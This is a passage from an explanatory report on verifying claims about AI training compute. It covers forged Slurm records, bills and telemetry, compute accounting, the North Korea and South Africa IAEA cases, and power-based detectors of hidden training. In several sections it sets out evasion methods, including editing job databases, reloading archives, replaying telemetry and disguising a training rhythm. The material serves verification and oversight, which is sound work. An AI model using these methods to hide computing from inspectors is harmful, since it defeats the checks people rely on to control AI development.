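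Checkpoints are just as easy to move. A 980 GB checkpoint takes about 80 seconds to copy over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. After training, the operator can discard the optimizer's state and keep only 140 GB of weights, which would look like any other model stored for serving users. Shavit warns that people can copy finished weights without leaving a trace.

Missing checkpoints are more informative when the operator says it trained a model. Nobody would plan a 21-day run on 4,096 chips without saving the model regularly, because at Meta's failure rates the run would fail between 25 and 70 times. If an operator claims to have spent those weeks training a permitted model but can produce neither a checkpoint nor the finished weights, its account has a serious gap.

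Deleted checkpoints can also leave signs in other records. Suppose the translation job was really training a 70-billion-weight model. If the operator saved the model only once a day, each failure would destroy about 12 hours of work on average, so even 25 failures would waste 300 of the job's 504 hours. The operator would have to save more often, and saving every three hours would write about 165 terabytes over the 21 days, compared with roughly 29 terabytes of finished translations. If the storage system keeps daily totals of data written, the difference could still be visible after the checkpoints are deleted. The operator could reduce this difference by keeping recent copies in other machines' memory or by sending them to storage that isn't on the list.

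## How easily can the records be forged or filled in later?

The operator in the invented case has handed over a job history, a bill, telemetry and a storage listing, nearly all of them written by its own software. The other state asked its question only after watching the site for three months, so the operator had plenty of time to change old records or to *backfill*, which means writing new records and passing them off as old. How hard such forgery is, and whether anyone can detect it, depends on which facts the operator falsifies.

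### Four ways to mislead an inspector

Suppose the "translate-archive" job was really a training run. The files could mislead the inspector in four ways:

| Failure | What happened in the invented case | What an examination of the files can find |
|---|---|---|
| False label | An engineer typed "translate-archive" when she submitted the training job, and Slurm logged it | Nothing, because the record is genuine |
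| Missing record | Staff started the training directly on the machines, without using Slurm | Very little, unless another system noticed that the machines were busy |
| Altered record | Somebody changed the label after the question arrived | Backups or exported copies with the original label |
| Invented record | Somebody wrote a whole new entry, with times and machines | Formats from the wrong date, and disagreements with other records |

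Forensic examiners look for signs that somebody changed a file after the event. This can, in principle, reveal records that were altered or fabricated later, but it can't reveal a label that was false from the start, because every backup contains the same label.

An operator that plans a violation doesn't need to forge records, because an engineer can simply enter a false job name. Only operators that didn't expect the question or had to change their story need to forge anything. Checking for forgery is still worthwhile, because it forces a dishonest operator to choose its cover story before it knows what inspectors will ask. The story then has to fit whatever happens during the run, such as 4,096 chips stopping and restarting together dozens of times.

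### Who can change a job history?

According to SchedMD's manual, Slurm's standard administration tool can change only seven fields in a job's record after the job has finished: three comments, two spaces for extra information, an exit code and the workload label. The job name, user, start time, end time and machine list are not among them. Users can edit some of the seven fields for their own jobs, including the exit code if they think Slurm was wrong about whether the job succeeded.

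The tool can also overwrite the resources recorded for a finished job, which can include its number of chips. The list omits this, but the same manual describes it a few lines earlier and warns that the change is permanent and that the original value "will be lost". An inspector should therefore calculate chip-hours from the list of machines rather than the recorded total.

These limits apply only to Slurm's own tool. Slurm stores the history in an ordinary database that the operator installs and runs, and anyone with full access to that database can change any entry using general-purpose software. SchedMD recommends several safeguards against users and intruders, such as authenticating every connection to the database service and hiding the database password from other users, but these don't prevent the operator from changing the records.

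Editing the database directly is risky for a forger, because its tables depend on one another and a mistake can leave inconsistencies that a forensic examiner would look for. In the support request *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table*, Nielsen (2025) asked SchedMD whether he could safely delete old job scripts by hand. A SchedMD engineer advised against manual changes in general, because it is easy to delete the wrong rows or cause inconsistent results.

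An operator can also add old records without editing any rows. Slurm can move old jobs out of the database into archive files, and an administrator can load those files back in later. This has legitimate uses. In another support request, *steps for loading archives in a separate database*, Créno (2020) explained that the Institut Pasteur, a French research institute, kept only three months of jobs in its main database and wanted to study a full year. But because archives can be reloaded, finding a job in the database today doesn't prove that it was there last month. The one check the manual describes during loading is for duplicates, where Slurm refuses a file whose records are already in the database.

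A careless forger could still leave clues. Slurm numbers jobs in order, so a new entry needs a number that fits its supposed date. Slurm also adds up usage every hour and stores the totals separately from the jobs. SchedMD's engineer told Créno that if an administrator loads jobs for a user whose account is no longer in the database, the jobs appear but some usage reports don't match. The layout of the tables can also change between major versions of Slurm, so an archive supposedly saved in 2024 would be hard to explain if it had the layout of a 2026 version. An administrator who knew about these clues could still forge the records, because Slurm can recalculate the totals and the operator can keep an old version of the software.

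Slurm also keeps a list of administrative changes, showing who made each one and when. An inspector should ask for this list, but it may not go back far. The operator can set Slurm to delete entries after a chosen period (the manual's example is 12 hours). Deleted entries are permanently lost unless the operator chooses to archive them.

Missing records are harder to interpret than altered ones, because honest operators' records have many gaps too. Nielsen's department never deletes its job entries, but it had not stored any job scripts because they would have filled up the database. He guessed that most sites wouldn't want scripts more than a few weeks old. SchedMD has since added a setting that deletes scripts while keeping the job entries. The script is one of the most useful parts of a job record, but an operator who can't produce one may have been following common practice.

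### Bills have more witnesses than telemetry

A provider's billing staff can correct an invoice, but customers can change only their own tags. The main safeguard against forgery is that the customer and its bank hold copies, which don't exist for internal charges. To create a backdated bill to an independent publisher, the operator would need the publisher's help and would still have no bank transfer from the right date. The payment would also have to appear in both companies' accounts, which outside auditors may examine.

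Telemetry is the easiest of the three to fake. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the operator's control reads the chip's counters. That software could report made-up values, or replay readings from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. They conclude that no improvement to the classifier would detect this. The classifier would be working correctly, but on readings from a different job.

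The coil clamped around the power cable avoids this problem, but inspectors would need physical access to the hardware and would probably have to monitor it continuously on site. The coil would also need its own protection against tampering.

The operator usually has the only copy of the telemetry, because few outsiders have a reason to keep another. But a tenant might record readings from the machines it rents, and the electricity company meters the site as a whole.

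### Who is under suspicion?

The same record can be strong evidence against one party and nearly worthless against another. The table shows roughly what each could change:

| Record | Tenant | Private operator | State that controls the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job history | The labels and a few other fields of its own jobs | Everything | Everything |
| Bill | Its own tags | Its own copy, but not the customer's or the bank's | Copies held by customers and banks in its territory |
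| Telemetry | Readings that its own software collects | All readings that the operator's software collects | Also the electricity company's readings |
| Copies out of its reach | The provider's | Those of independent customers, banks and suppliers | Those of foreign companies and governments |

How easily a tenant can forge records depends largely on what it rents. A tenant that submits jobs to a provider's Slurm cluster can't alter the machine list or the times. But a tenant that rents whole machines often installs its own copy of Slurm. It then controls the job history, though the provider still controls the bill.

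A private operator controls every record made inside its building, but it can't easily change what its customers, bank and suppliers wrote down at the time. A state may be able to, by ordering a domestic bank or electricity company to quietly replace its records. In the invented case, the operator is a company, but the inspector represents another state and can't assume that the company's own government is neutral. If the publisher and its bank are in the same country as the operator, their copies are weaker evidence than they would be in an ordinary commercial dispute. A foreign chip supplier's repair records would be stronger evidence than those copies.

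### The price of a consistent story

A realistic job history is easy to produce. Researchers have generated artificial histories for decades because they need data to test schedulers and few companies publish real ones. They usually measure a real history and generate new jobs with similar sizes, durations and arrival times. More recent programs use neural networks trained on real cloud records. An operator has an even better starting point because it can copy patterns from its own past months.

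However, these programs only have to produce typical jobs, while a forger's jobs must also agree with particular events in other records. Suppose the operator invents a 21-day job on 4,096 chips and includes 40 failures, a plausible number at Meta's failure rates. The monitoring system should show that a machine stopped reporting at the time of each failure. Some failures should have a repair ticket, and if a technician replaced a chip, the supplier should have a record of the return with the chip's serial number. Network logs should show the job reloading its data after each restart, and engineers on call overnight should have sent each other messages about the failures.

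Software can now write thousands of plausible messages, so volume is no longer much of an obstacle. The hard part is making every message fit the right person, machine and hour, and removing genuine messages that contradict the false account. This takes people from several teams. An inspector could interview any of them, and any of them might become a whistleblower. There is no published estimate of the cost, which would vary enormously with the number of outside companies involved.

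An operator can avoid most of the work of forging records by falsifying only the job's purpose. In the invented case, the chips really were busy, so if the operator was secretly training a model, the restarts, repair tickets and returned chips would all be real, and their times would match. The operator would only have to falsify the job's label, a contract with the publisher, and perhaps some files. An inspector who spent weeks matching repair tickets to the job history would confirm only the undisputed fact that something large ran on those machines for 21 days.

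Inspectors would do better to concentrate on records that would differ between translation and training. These include messages in which engineers discuss the quality of the translations or whether the model is still improving, evidence that the publisher sent an archive and checked what came back, and the amount of data the job wrote to storage. Such records are much harder to change later than a label, especially when the publisher has its own copies. Checkpoints are also useful, although researchers have shown that some false proofs of training can pass the original tests.

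### Can statistics reveal invented data?

People are bad at inventing random numbers, and auditors have long used this to find fraud. One common test is based on Benford's law. In many collections of numbers that range over several powers of ten, small first digits are more common than large ones:

share of numbers beginning with digit *d* = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers should begin with 1, and fewer than 5% with 9. Honest job histories can fail this test for ordinary reasons, even though the wide range of job durations, from a few seconds to weeks, seems to suit it. Meta limits jobs on its clusters to seven days, or 604,800 seconds, so jobs stopped at the limit could give an honest history too many durations that begin with 6.

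The timing of failures is a better test because there is reason to expect a particular pattern. If hardware fails at random at a steady average rate, the gaps between failures vary widely. With 50 failures in 504 hours, the average gap is about ten hours, but about 11 gaps should be shorter than two and a half hours and about seven longer than 20 hours. Somebody making up failures by hand would probably space them too evenly. A job with no failures at all would be even stranger, unless software had replaced the broken machines without a restart. If 25 failures are expected, the chance of having none is about one in 70 billion.

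These tests catch unskilled forgers, but passing them doesn't show that the data are genuine, because a short program can draw failure times from the correct distribution. Honest data can also fail the tests, because one faulty switch or a bad batch of parts can produce many failures close together. A suspicious result therefore doesn't prove forgery, but it is a reason to ask for the repair tickets.

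Replayed telemetry would pass tests of this kind because the readings are real, but an inspector can look for the original. Nine counters read once a second produce 540 readings a minute, and a busy chip is very unlikely to repeat all of them exactly. If the same minute appears twice in the operator's archive, somebody probably copied it. The operator could avoid detection by deleting the original or adding small random changes to the copy. It would also have to adjust the temperatures if the cooling system was working differently in the week being faked, and make the total power match the electricity meter.

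### North Korea: when the samples disagreed

Nuclear inspectors have dealt for decades with states that use their own records to support claims about what their plants did years earlier. In its first declaration to the IAEA, sent on 4 May 1992, North Korea reported that it had reprocessed used fuel from a small reactor at Yongbyon only once, in 1990. Reprocessing dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium and leaves radioactive waste behind.

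Inspectors took samples of both the plutonium and the waste. Each contains a mixture of isotopes, which are heavier and lighter versions of the same element, and the mixture depends partly on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same operation should therefore match, but these did not. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, the IAEA (1993) compared them to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch indicated that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that the inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested that it had reprocessed fuel several times.

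The inspectors asked for the plants' operating records and for explanations. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea offered neither satisfactory explanations nor adequate documents. Better documents might not have helped it much, because they could not have changed the isotopes in the samples.

The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, the inspectors wanted to examine two sites they suspected of holding waste. Several kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but reprocessing leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste for every kilogram, which is much harder to hide. Satellite pictures showed that workers had covered one site with earth and planted trees on it. North Korea refused access to both, and on 1 April 1993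 the IAEA's board found that it was not complying with its agreement. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) stated that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

In May 2008, during talks on ending its nuclear programme, North Korea finally gave the United States about 18,000 pages of records from the Yongbyon reactor and reprocessing plant. Analysts could use records like these to work out how long the reactor had run and how much plutonium it should have made. But a state willing to falsify a total could also falsify the daily figures behind it. Samples from the reactor's graphite core would have provided an independent check, because years of exposure to neutrons change the traces of other elements in the graphite. The two sides never agreed on rules for taking samples, so nobody could test the records this way. According to a 2022 IAEA report quoted by Hiroshima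 for Peace, a website on nuclear disarmament, the agency had had no access to Yongbyon since April 2009.

### South Africa: true records of a secret programme

South Africa is the best example of inspectors successfully using old records. It agreed to inspections in September 1991 and then declared a stock of highly enriched uranium, the kind that a simple nuclear bomb needs. The inspectors could measure what was in storage, but they also had to find out whether anything was missing from the declaration. They called these questions correctness and completeness, which correspond roughly to Baker and colleagues' subgoals 1.A and 2.A.

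Most of the uranium came from a pilot plant that had produced highly enriched uranium between 1978 and 1989, with one break of about two years. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. The inspectors considered these insufficient, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), so South Africa added accounting records, figures for imports and transfers, and data on electricity use since 1980. Luckily for the inspectors, many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required plants to keep them for only five years.

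The obvious check was to compare how much uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, had entered and left the plant:

uranium-235 in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the leftovers + losses

The two sides didn't balance. The plant's managers had measured the valuable product carefully but had no proper programme for measuring the leftovers, which they considered nearly worthless. The discrepancy could therefore have come from missing uranium or from poor bookkeeping.

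Rich, an IAEA analyst, described what he did next in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews recorded by PNNL, an American national laboratory. He and his colleagues used hand calculators to reconstruct 15 years of the plant's operation and estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could reasonably have made. He said he didn't know the declared amount until he had given his own estimate. This was a sensible precaution, because someone who knows the expected answer can easily adjust uncertain assumptions to reach it. An inspector of an AI cluster could likewise estimate the amount of computing before seeing the operator's declaration.

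The inspectors also checked whether the records were forgeries. South Africa didn't let them take the originals out of the country, but it let them take samples. The FBI and agencies from other countries examined the samples, and all of them found that the dates were right. Rich had never doubted it. After reading the logs for a while, he recognised the habits of the individual writers, and he didn't think anyone could have faked those.

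After four more visits and a closer study of particular periods, the discrepancy became much smaller. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. The inspectors needed both the records, which showed how much uranium there should be, and measurements of the material in storage, which confirmed that it was there.

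On 24 March 1993, however, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that neither the original declaration nor the IAEA's September 1992 report had mentioned a weapons programme. The production records were genuine and detailed, and they matched the declared amount of uranium, but they didn't show what it had been for. One inspector later told PNNL that the quantity was far too large for the country's research reactor, and that the IAEA would have had to reveal the programme if South Africa had not, but the agency's 1992 report raised no such suspicion.

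South Africa cooperated, but some records had never existed. The weapons programme had used natural and depleted uranium in experiments, but according to the IAEA, nobody recorded how much because the staff considered it ordinary metal. South Africa also kept the names of some foreign suppliers secret, so inspectors never saw the shipping documents for those imports. Those documents were among the few that someone outside South Africa could have confirmed.

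### Computing leaves no waste to sample

Plutonium and its waste keep physical evidence of how they were made for decades, even if someone falsifies the records, but a calculation leaves no comparable evidence in an AI chip. The electricity turns into heat, which the cooling system removes, and the next job overwrites the memory. A trained model is the closest thing to a product, but an operator can move or delete it as easily as any other checkpoint.

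Electricity records are a partial substitute. They helped in South Africa because inspectors could compare them with the plant's other operating data. A cluster's electricity records could show that its chips were busy in a particular week, and a foreign or independent electricity company would be a credible source for them. But the records can't show what the chips calculated, and Kimpson and colleagues found that even the amount of computing behind an energy total is very uncertain.

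Digital records can't be dated the way ink and paper can, because an administrator can set a file's creation date to any value. Machine-written logs also lack the personal habits that persuaded Rich. A digital record can be dated reliably only if somebody outside the operator's control received a copy, or a hash of it, at the time. Shavit's proposal for chips that store hashes of the models they train would leave a trace of that training in the hardware, but only for work done after the chips start storing hashes.

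## Can the records account for all the computing that was done?

Even if every field in the "translate-archive" entry is accurate, the job accounts for less than a tenth of the chip-hours the cluster used while the other state was watching it. The job held 4,096 chips for 21 days, or about 2.1 million chip-hours, out of a total of 21.6 million. At 40% utilization, the remaining chip-hours were enough for 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

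To rule out a large undeclared run, the operator has to explain nearly all the chip time. In *compute accounting*, the inspector estimates how much computing a cluster did, subtracts the declared work, and checks whether the remainder could hide a violation. Heim and colleagues used the term only for the estimate, which already limits how big any single unknown job could have been. Baker and colleagues added the subtraction. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors that certify what AI chips do, explains how a developer could prove it took no part in a forbidden training run. The developer would show that none of its workloads contributed to the run, and that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centers.

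The remainder doesn't have to be zero. At 40% utilization, H100s need about 7 million chip-hours to do 10²⁵ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 3.5 million with 8-bit numbers. A remainder below 3.5 million chip-hours is probably too small to include a reportable run.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the subtraction:

| Method | Total computing | Part explained by declared work |
|---|---|---|
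| Assume efficient use | Chips × hours in use | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization) |
| Estimate operations from power | Power × operations per joule, added up over time | Declared operations × (operations the chips did ÷ operations the model needed) |
| Match physical signatures | Chips × hours in use | Chip-hours with readings that match a verified job |

The first method needs the least equipment, and it is the only one of the three that an inspector could apply to a past period with just a chip count and a declaration.

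### The same totals from two operators

Suppose the other state also asks about the 60 days before its monitoring began. The operator declares that all 10,000 H100 chips served chatbot users until it switched them to translation, and that a model with 70 billion weights processed 50 trillion tokens in that time.

The cluster had 10,000 × 24 × 60, or 14.4 million, chip-hours available. At two operations per weight for each token, the declared work comes to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chips ran at 20% utilization while serving, that work explains:

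7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 3,600 × 0.20) ≈ 9.8 million chip-hours

This leaves 4.6 million. The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization:

| Utilization while serving | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over | Training possible at 40%, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.7 million | None: the declared work doesn't fit | None |
| 13.7% | 14.4 million | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 9.8 million | 4.6 million | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
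| 30% | 6.6 million | 7.8 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Above about 27%, the leftover chip-hours are enough for a training run that the operator should have reported. The last column assumes 16-bit training. With 8-bit training, even the 4.6 million chip-hours left over at 20% would allow about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose two operators each have 10,000 chips and process 50 trillion tokens with the same chatbot model in the same number of days. The first runs the chatbot inefficiently, at 13.7% utilization, and needs every chip. The second runs it at 30%, needs only about 4,550 chips, and secretly trains another model on the remaining 5,450. If the second operator declares that all 10,000 chips served users, that will be its only false figure. Both operators will have declared the same model, tokens, chips and days, so arithmetic on these totals can't distinguish them.

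Baker and colleagues want the inspector to assume high utilization, so that an efficient operator can't leave the hours it saves unaccounted for. But this assumption can make an honest operator with lower utilization look guilty. They suggest basing it on what similar services achieve and offering technical help to operators that fall short. The help might include payment, since sharing efficient methods with a rival state amounts to technology transfer.

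### How inefficient is an honest service?

An honest operator's utilization could match any row of that table. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, uses default ranges of 30–45% for large-scale training and less than 10% for generating text when memory speed is the limit. The 40% assumed here for training is therefore reasonable, but a chatbot's utilization could be almost any value.

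*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this variation on one H100 by recording how busy the chip's arithmetic units were during the main multiplications of several language models. The average was 92% when the chip processed new prompts and 9.4% when it generated replies for between one and eight users at a time. Even the 9.4% overstates the useful work, because the chip multiplies in blocks of 64 rows and eight users fill only eight of them.

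A service with few users at once therefore wastes most of each chip's capacity. This fits fairly well with the operator's claim that demand for the chatbot was falling.

Speed is another legitimate reason for low utilization. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a simple estimate that spreading a multiplication across eight times as many chips could make it four times as fast while halving utilization. A company that promises quick replies might accept that trade. An inspector can check part of this explanation by timing the chatbot's replies, although this shows only how fast the service is today.

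Figures from a real service suggest that 20% is plausible. In early 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published statistics for one day of serving users. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), DeepSeek's models handled 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. Of the input tokens, 342 billion were already in a cache, which stores results from earlier requests so that the chips needn't repeat the work. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's account, gives an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800 chips each, or 43,536 chip-hours for the day.

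DeepSeek's models used about 37 billion weights per token, and the H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100. Excluding cached tokens, the chips did about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 21% of what they could have done at peak speed. Counting every token would raise the figure to 37%. Both percentages are rough estimates from the company's own numbers, and they omit the extra computing that long conversations need.

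If the operator's 50 trillion tokens in the invented case included the same share of cached tokens as DeepSeek's, its chips processed only 28 trillion. At 20% utilization, the unexplained remainder would grow from 4.6 million to 8.9 million chip-hours, and the possible training from 6.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector should ask how many tokens the chips actually processed before calculating the remainder.

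### Do power and signatures narrow it down?

The second method estimates operations directly from power measurements, which avoids guessing utilization, but it has to allow for work that the chips do twice. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, so the chips do more operations than the model needs. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could hide other computing among these extra operations. Baker and colleagues would set the ratio in the table low, with 1 as the strictest value, or write a maximum into the agreement. Inference normally doesn't repeat work this way, so the ratio for a chatbot is 1.

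The number of operations per joule varies, which is the harder problem with any energy total. If power readings for the 60 days imply 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, subtracting the declared 7 × 10²⁴ leaves 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. But if the true total is 50% higher than that estimate, the remainder is 1.1 × 10²⁵.

Baker and colleagues also point out that one power reading may fit several kinds of work, and that an operator can exploit this ambiguity. In their example, one server could have done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while a second could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare 100 units of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, when it actually did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. The power readings would match, but the operator would have accounted for only half of its computing. The proposed remedy is to reject declarations in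 which swapping the jobs between servers would have got more done, since an honest operator would normally have made that swap.

The third method is to check whether each chip's readings look like those of a job that the inspector has already verified. Its accuracy depends on the classifier and the readings, which rarely survive in enough detail. Even a perfect match might not account for all the computing, because an operator might squeeze the declared job onto fewer chips, or into less time, while preserving its pattern of power use. Baker and colleagues don't know whether this is practical and want researchers to test it.

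A gap in the reference recordings can make such a method miss training, as can hidden training in them. Kimpson found that his monitor stopped flagging training, again without extra false alarms, when one honest workload was missing from the recordings used to define normal behaviour but present in those used to set the alarm level.

The methods work better together. If an operator found a way to serve users at 30% utilization instead of the 20% the inspector assumed, the new software would probably also change the pattern of power use. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still describes indirect methods as hard to make robust against an adversary.

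Scher and Thiergart prefer an alternative that doesn't depend on efficiency. Inspectors would divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the much larger exchanges needed to train one model across many groups. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s would need more than six years to do 10²⁵ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, so the operator wouldn't have to explain what each group did. The limits might also block services that produce images or video, and they can't help with computing done before they were installed.

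### Is the declared work real?

All these methods subtract work that the operator declared, so a dishonest operator can shrink the remainder by declaring too much. According to Baker and colleagues, an operator could count the same work several times, submit code containing pointless calculations that it never ran, or declare that a large model wrote replies that a much smaller program could have predicted.

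An inspector can detect invented requests by rerunning a random sample of the request log, as with the translations. If 5% of the requests are false, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The operator has to hand over the full list before the inspector chooses the sample. Otherwise, it could prepare only the requests it expects to be tested.

A successful rerun shows that the model could have produced the reply, but not that it did so on this cluster or only once. Baker and colleagues would therefore search for duplicates and expect the operator to answer most repeated requests from a cache. They would also compare intermediate results from inside the model, which would be harder to reproduce with an imitation that uses less computing. They consider pointless code harder to detect than either duplicates or imitations.

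The request log can also help the inspector estimate utilization. If the log records each request's arrival time and length, the inspector can replay a few randomly chosen hours of traffic on some of the same machines and see how many chips it needs. If traffic that supposedly occupied 10,000 chips would fit on 4,600, the operator has to explain why it used the other 5,400.

The operator might reply that its software was worse at the time. That could well be true, because serving software improves quickly, but a cheating operator could install efficient software early, train on the chips this frees, and show the inspector the old version. The number of unexplained chip-hours therefore depends on when the upgrade happened. If utilization rose from 13.7% to 30% after day 20 while traffic stayed the same, the last 40 days would contain about 5.2 million unexplained chip-hours. Installation logs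 and the company's code history should show the date. If the software came from an outside supplier, the supplier may also have a record of the download.

### What a real switch leaves behind

Moving machines from one kind of work to another is not suspicious in itself. DeepSeek reports that it used fewer machines for serving at night and gave the others to research and training. The service occupied 278 machines at its peak and averaged 226.75 over the day, so roughly 18% of its peak capacity was available for other work. If an operator with the same pattern of use declared that all 10,000 chips had served users for 60 days, it would be overstating that use by about 2.7 million chip-hours, though the other work may have been innocent.

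The operator in the invented case claims something more drastic, a single switch of the whole cluster from chatbot to translation. That should have changed several records at about the same time:

| Record | What a real switch should leave | What would count against the story |
|---|---|---|
| Request logs | Chatbot requests stop reaching these machines and the publisher's work begins | Many machines had never answered a chatbot user |
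| Customers' bills | Charges to the publisher begin, and any remaining chatbot charges refer to other machines | Chatbot customers paid for far fewer tokens than the operator declared |
| Outgoing traffic | Short replies to many users give way to large transfers to one customer | Less text left the site than the declared replies contained |
| Meter readings | A daily rise and fall gives way to a steady load, perhaps after a dip | The steady load began weeks before the switch |
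| Software records | Machines restart and load the translation model | Some machines loaded training software, or had never loaded the chatbot |

If demand for the chatbot fell without disappearing, the operator's other clusters must have served the remaining users. Request logs from those clusters should show these users' requests starting on the day this cluster stopped serving them.

Bills provide a check on the size of the service before the switch. Analytics Vidhya reports that DeepSeek's 776 billion daily tokens would have earned $562,027 if all had been charged at the standard price. At that rate, 50 trillion tokens would bring in about $36 million. A chatbot with many free users would earn much less, so low revenue alone doesn't disprove the token count. But if the operator says that most of its users were paying customers, their bank transfers should add up to roughly the expected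 amount. Large customers may also have their own logs of what they sent and received. Baker and colleagues suggest this arrangement so that the AI company doesn't have to store sensitive conversations.

The declared token count implies a minimum amount of outgoing traffic. If replies made up the same share of tokens as at DeepSeek, the chatbot wrote about 11 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, that is 43 terabytes, or perhaps a third as much after compression. Replies also carry addresses and formatting, so the real traffic should be larger. If the site's internet provider recorded only two terabytes leaving in 60 days, the declared count is almost certainly false. As with the translations, heavy traffic would prove little.

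Meter readings help most when the inspector compares them with the request log. In the cheating operator's cluster, only the 4,550 chips that serve users do less work at night, while the others train around the clock. If requests fall by two-thirds overnight but power use hardly falls, either something else is running or the idle machines are wasting a lot of electricity. The operator can test the second explanation in front of the inspector by leaving some machines idle and measuring their power use.

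A faster meter could reveal the training itself. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that uses power readings for a whole data center, taken outside the operator's control. It looks for the rhythm of training steps, which repeat about once a second. The rhythm drifts when a chip slows down or a network link gets congested, so the detector tracks it with a technique borrowed from sonar. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it recognised at least 96% of five-minute samples of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of inference samples.

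The best disguise found was to vary the work in each training step by an extreme amount. This hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments, the disguised training also needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If those figures held at full scale, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden training would achieve only as much as 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of normal training, although it would still break a rule based on total FLOP.

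These detection results come from simulated power readings. The simulation usually gave one main job 90% of the computing power, so training on half of the simulated cluster would leave a weaker signal. Other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the detector. If the electricity company recorded only one reading every 15 minutes, its archive would not show the rhythm.

The meter and the software restarts can confirm the date of a switch, but a switch from chatbot to training would look much the same in both. The publisher's payments, its copies of the files and the transfers between the two companies are better evidence for the translation claim, partly because outsiders hold some of those records. Harack and colleagues argue more generally that every verification tool is imperfect and that inspectors need to combine tools so that one covers another's weaknesses.

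### What if the operator says it wasn't AI?

An operator might instead attribute the leftover chip-hours to climate simulation, drug screening or cryptocurrency mining. AI chips can do all of these, and none of them produces tokens or model weights from which to calculate how much computing was done.

Inspectors can still check many simulations by rerunning parts of them. Long simulations usually save checkpoints too. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning randomly chosen segments between checkpoints, as proof-of-learning does for training runs. If a drug-screening program examines millions of molecules separately, inspectors could repeat the analysis for a random sample.

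The inspector should time these reruns as well as compare the results. Suppose the job history records that a segment occupied 512 chips for six hours, but the rerun takes only two hours on the same number of chips. The simulation is real, but it accounts for only a third of the chip time recorded for it. This check doesn't need a FLOP count, so it works for programs whose efficiency nobody can predict.

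Claims of cryptocurrency mining can be checked more directly because some currencies require *proof of work*, a number that takes an enormous amount of trial and error to find but is easy to verify. Scher and Thiergart suggest using these proofs to confirm such claims. However, a proof shows only that somebody did the calculation, not which machines did it. An operator claiming to mine Bitcoin could buy proofs cheaply from owners of specialised mining machines while its own AI chips trained a model. The inspector would have to link the proofs to the cluster, for example by having its chips solve new puzzles at random times.

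If nobody can repeat a program, the inspector may still be able to classify it from its code or from how it moves data. Some operators could show the code, since a weather model, for example, may contain nothing secret. Baker and colleagues also suggest avoiding the problem in future by running such work on ordinary processors, or by using neural networks for it so that inspectors can treat it as AI. Either change might be expensive for a laboratory that already has well-tested simulation software.

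*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that a secure processor issue a receipt for each workload. An operator could combine a month of receipts into one statement that certain chips did no AI work, without revealing what they simulated. The same processor could confirm that a chip was idle or switched off. These receipts would make the subtraction much easier, but they wouldn't cover work done before the processors were installed.

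### After an ambiguous result

The inspector may do all this and still be unable to explain 3 to 5 million chip-hours. That is too much to dismiss, particularly if the cluster could have trained with 8-bit numbers, but it doesn't prove a violation.

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with a request for clarification. In arms control, rival states have used permanent commissions of experts to settle such technical questions before they become political disputes. The inspector might ask how many tokens came from the cache, when the serving software changed, and which machines never handled a user request. A good answer would be specific enough to test. If the operator says that a faulty cooling system idled 1,500 chips for a month, that would account for about 1.1 million chip-hours, and the repair company should have an invoice that the inspector can check.

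If the answers don't help, the next step is to investigate the machines, dates or people involved. The inspector could rerun far more requests from the doubtful weeks, interview the engineers who were on duty, and obtain detailed meter data for one part of the building. This would cost too much to do everywhere but is manageable for a single cluster and a few weeks. The IAEA does something comparable when it has a nuclear plant remeasure its whole stock of material. The expense and disruption also give honest operators a reason to keep good records.

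If an investigation escalates further, inspectors might, with the operator's agreement, read code that would normally stay confidential. In an extreme case, they might demand that the operator switch off some of its clusters until they finish. This would stop any violation still under way on those machines, but it would not explain the earlier chip-hours.

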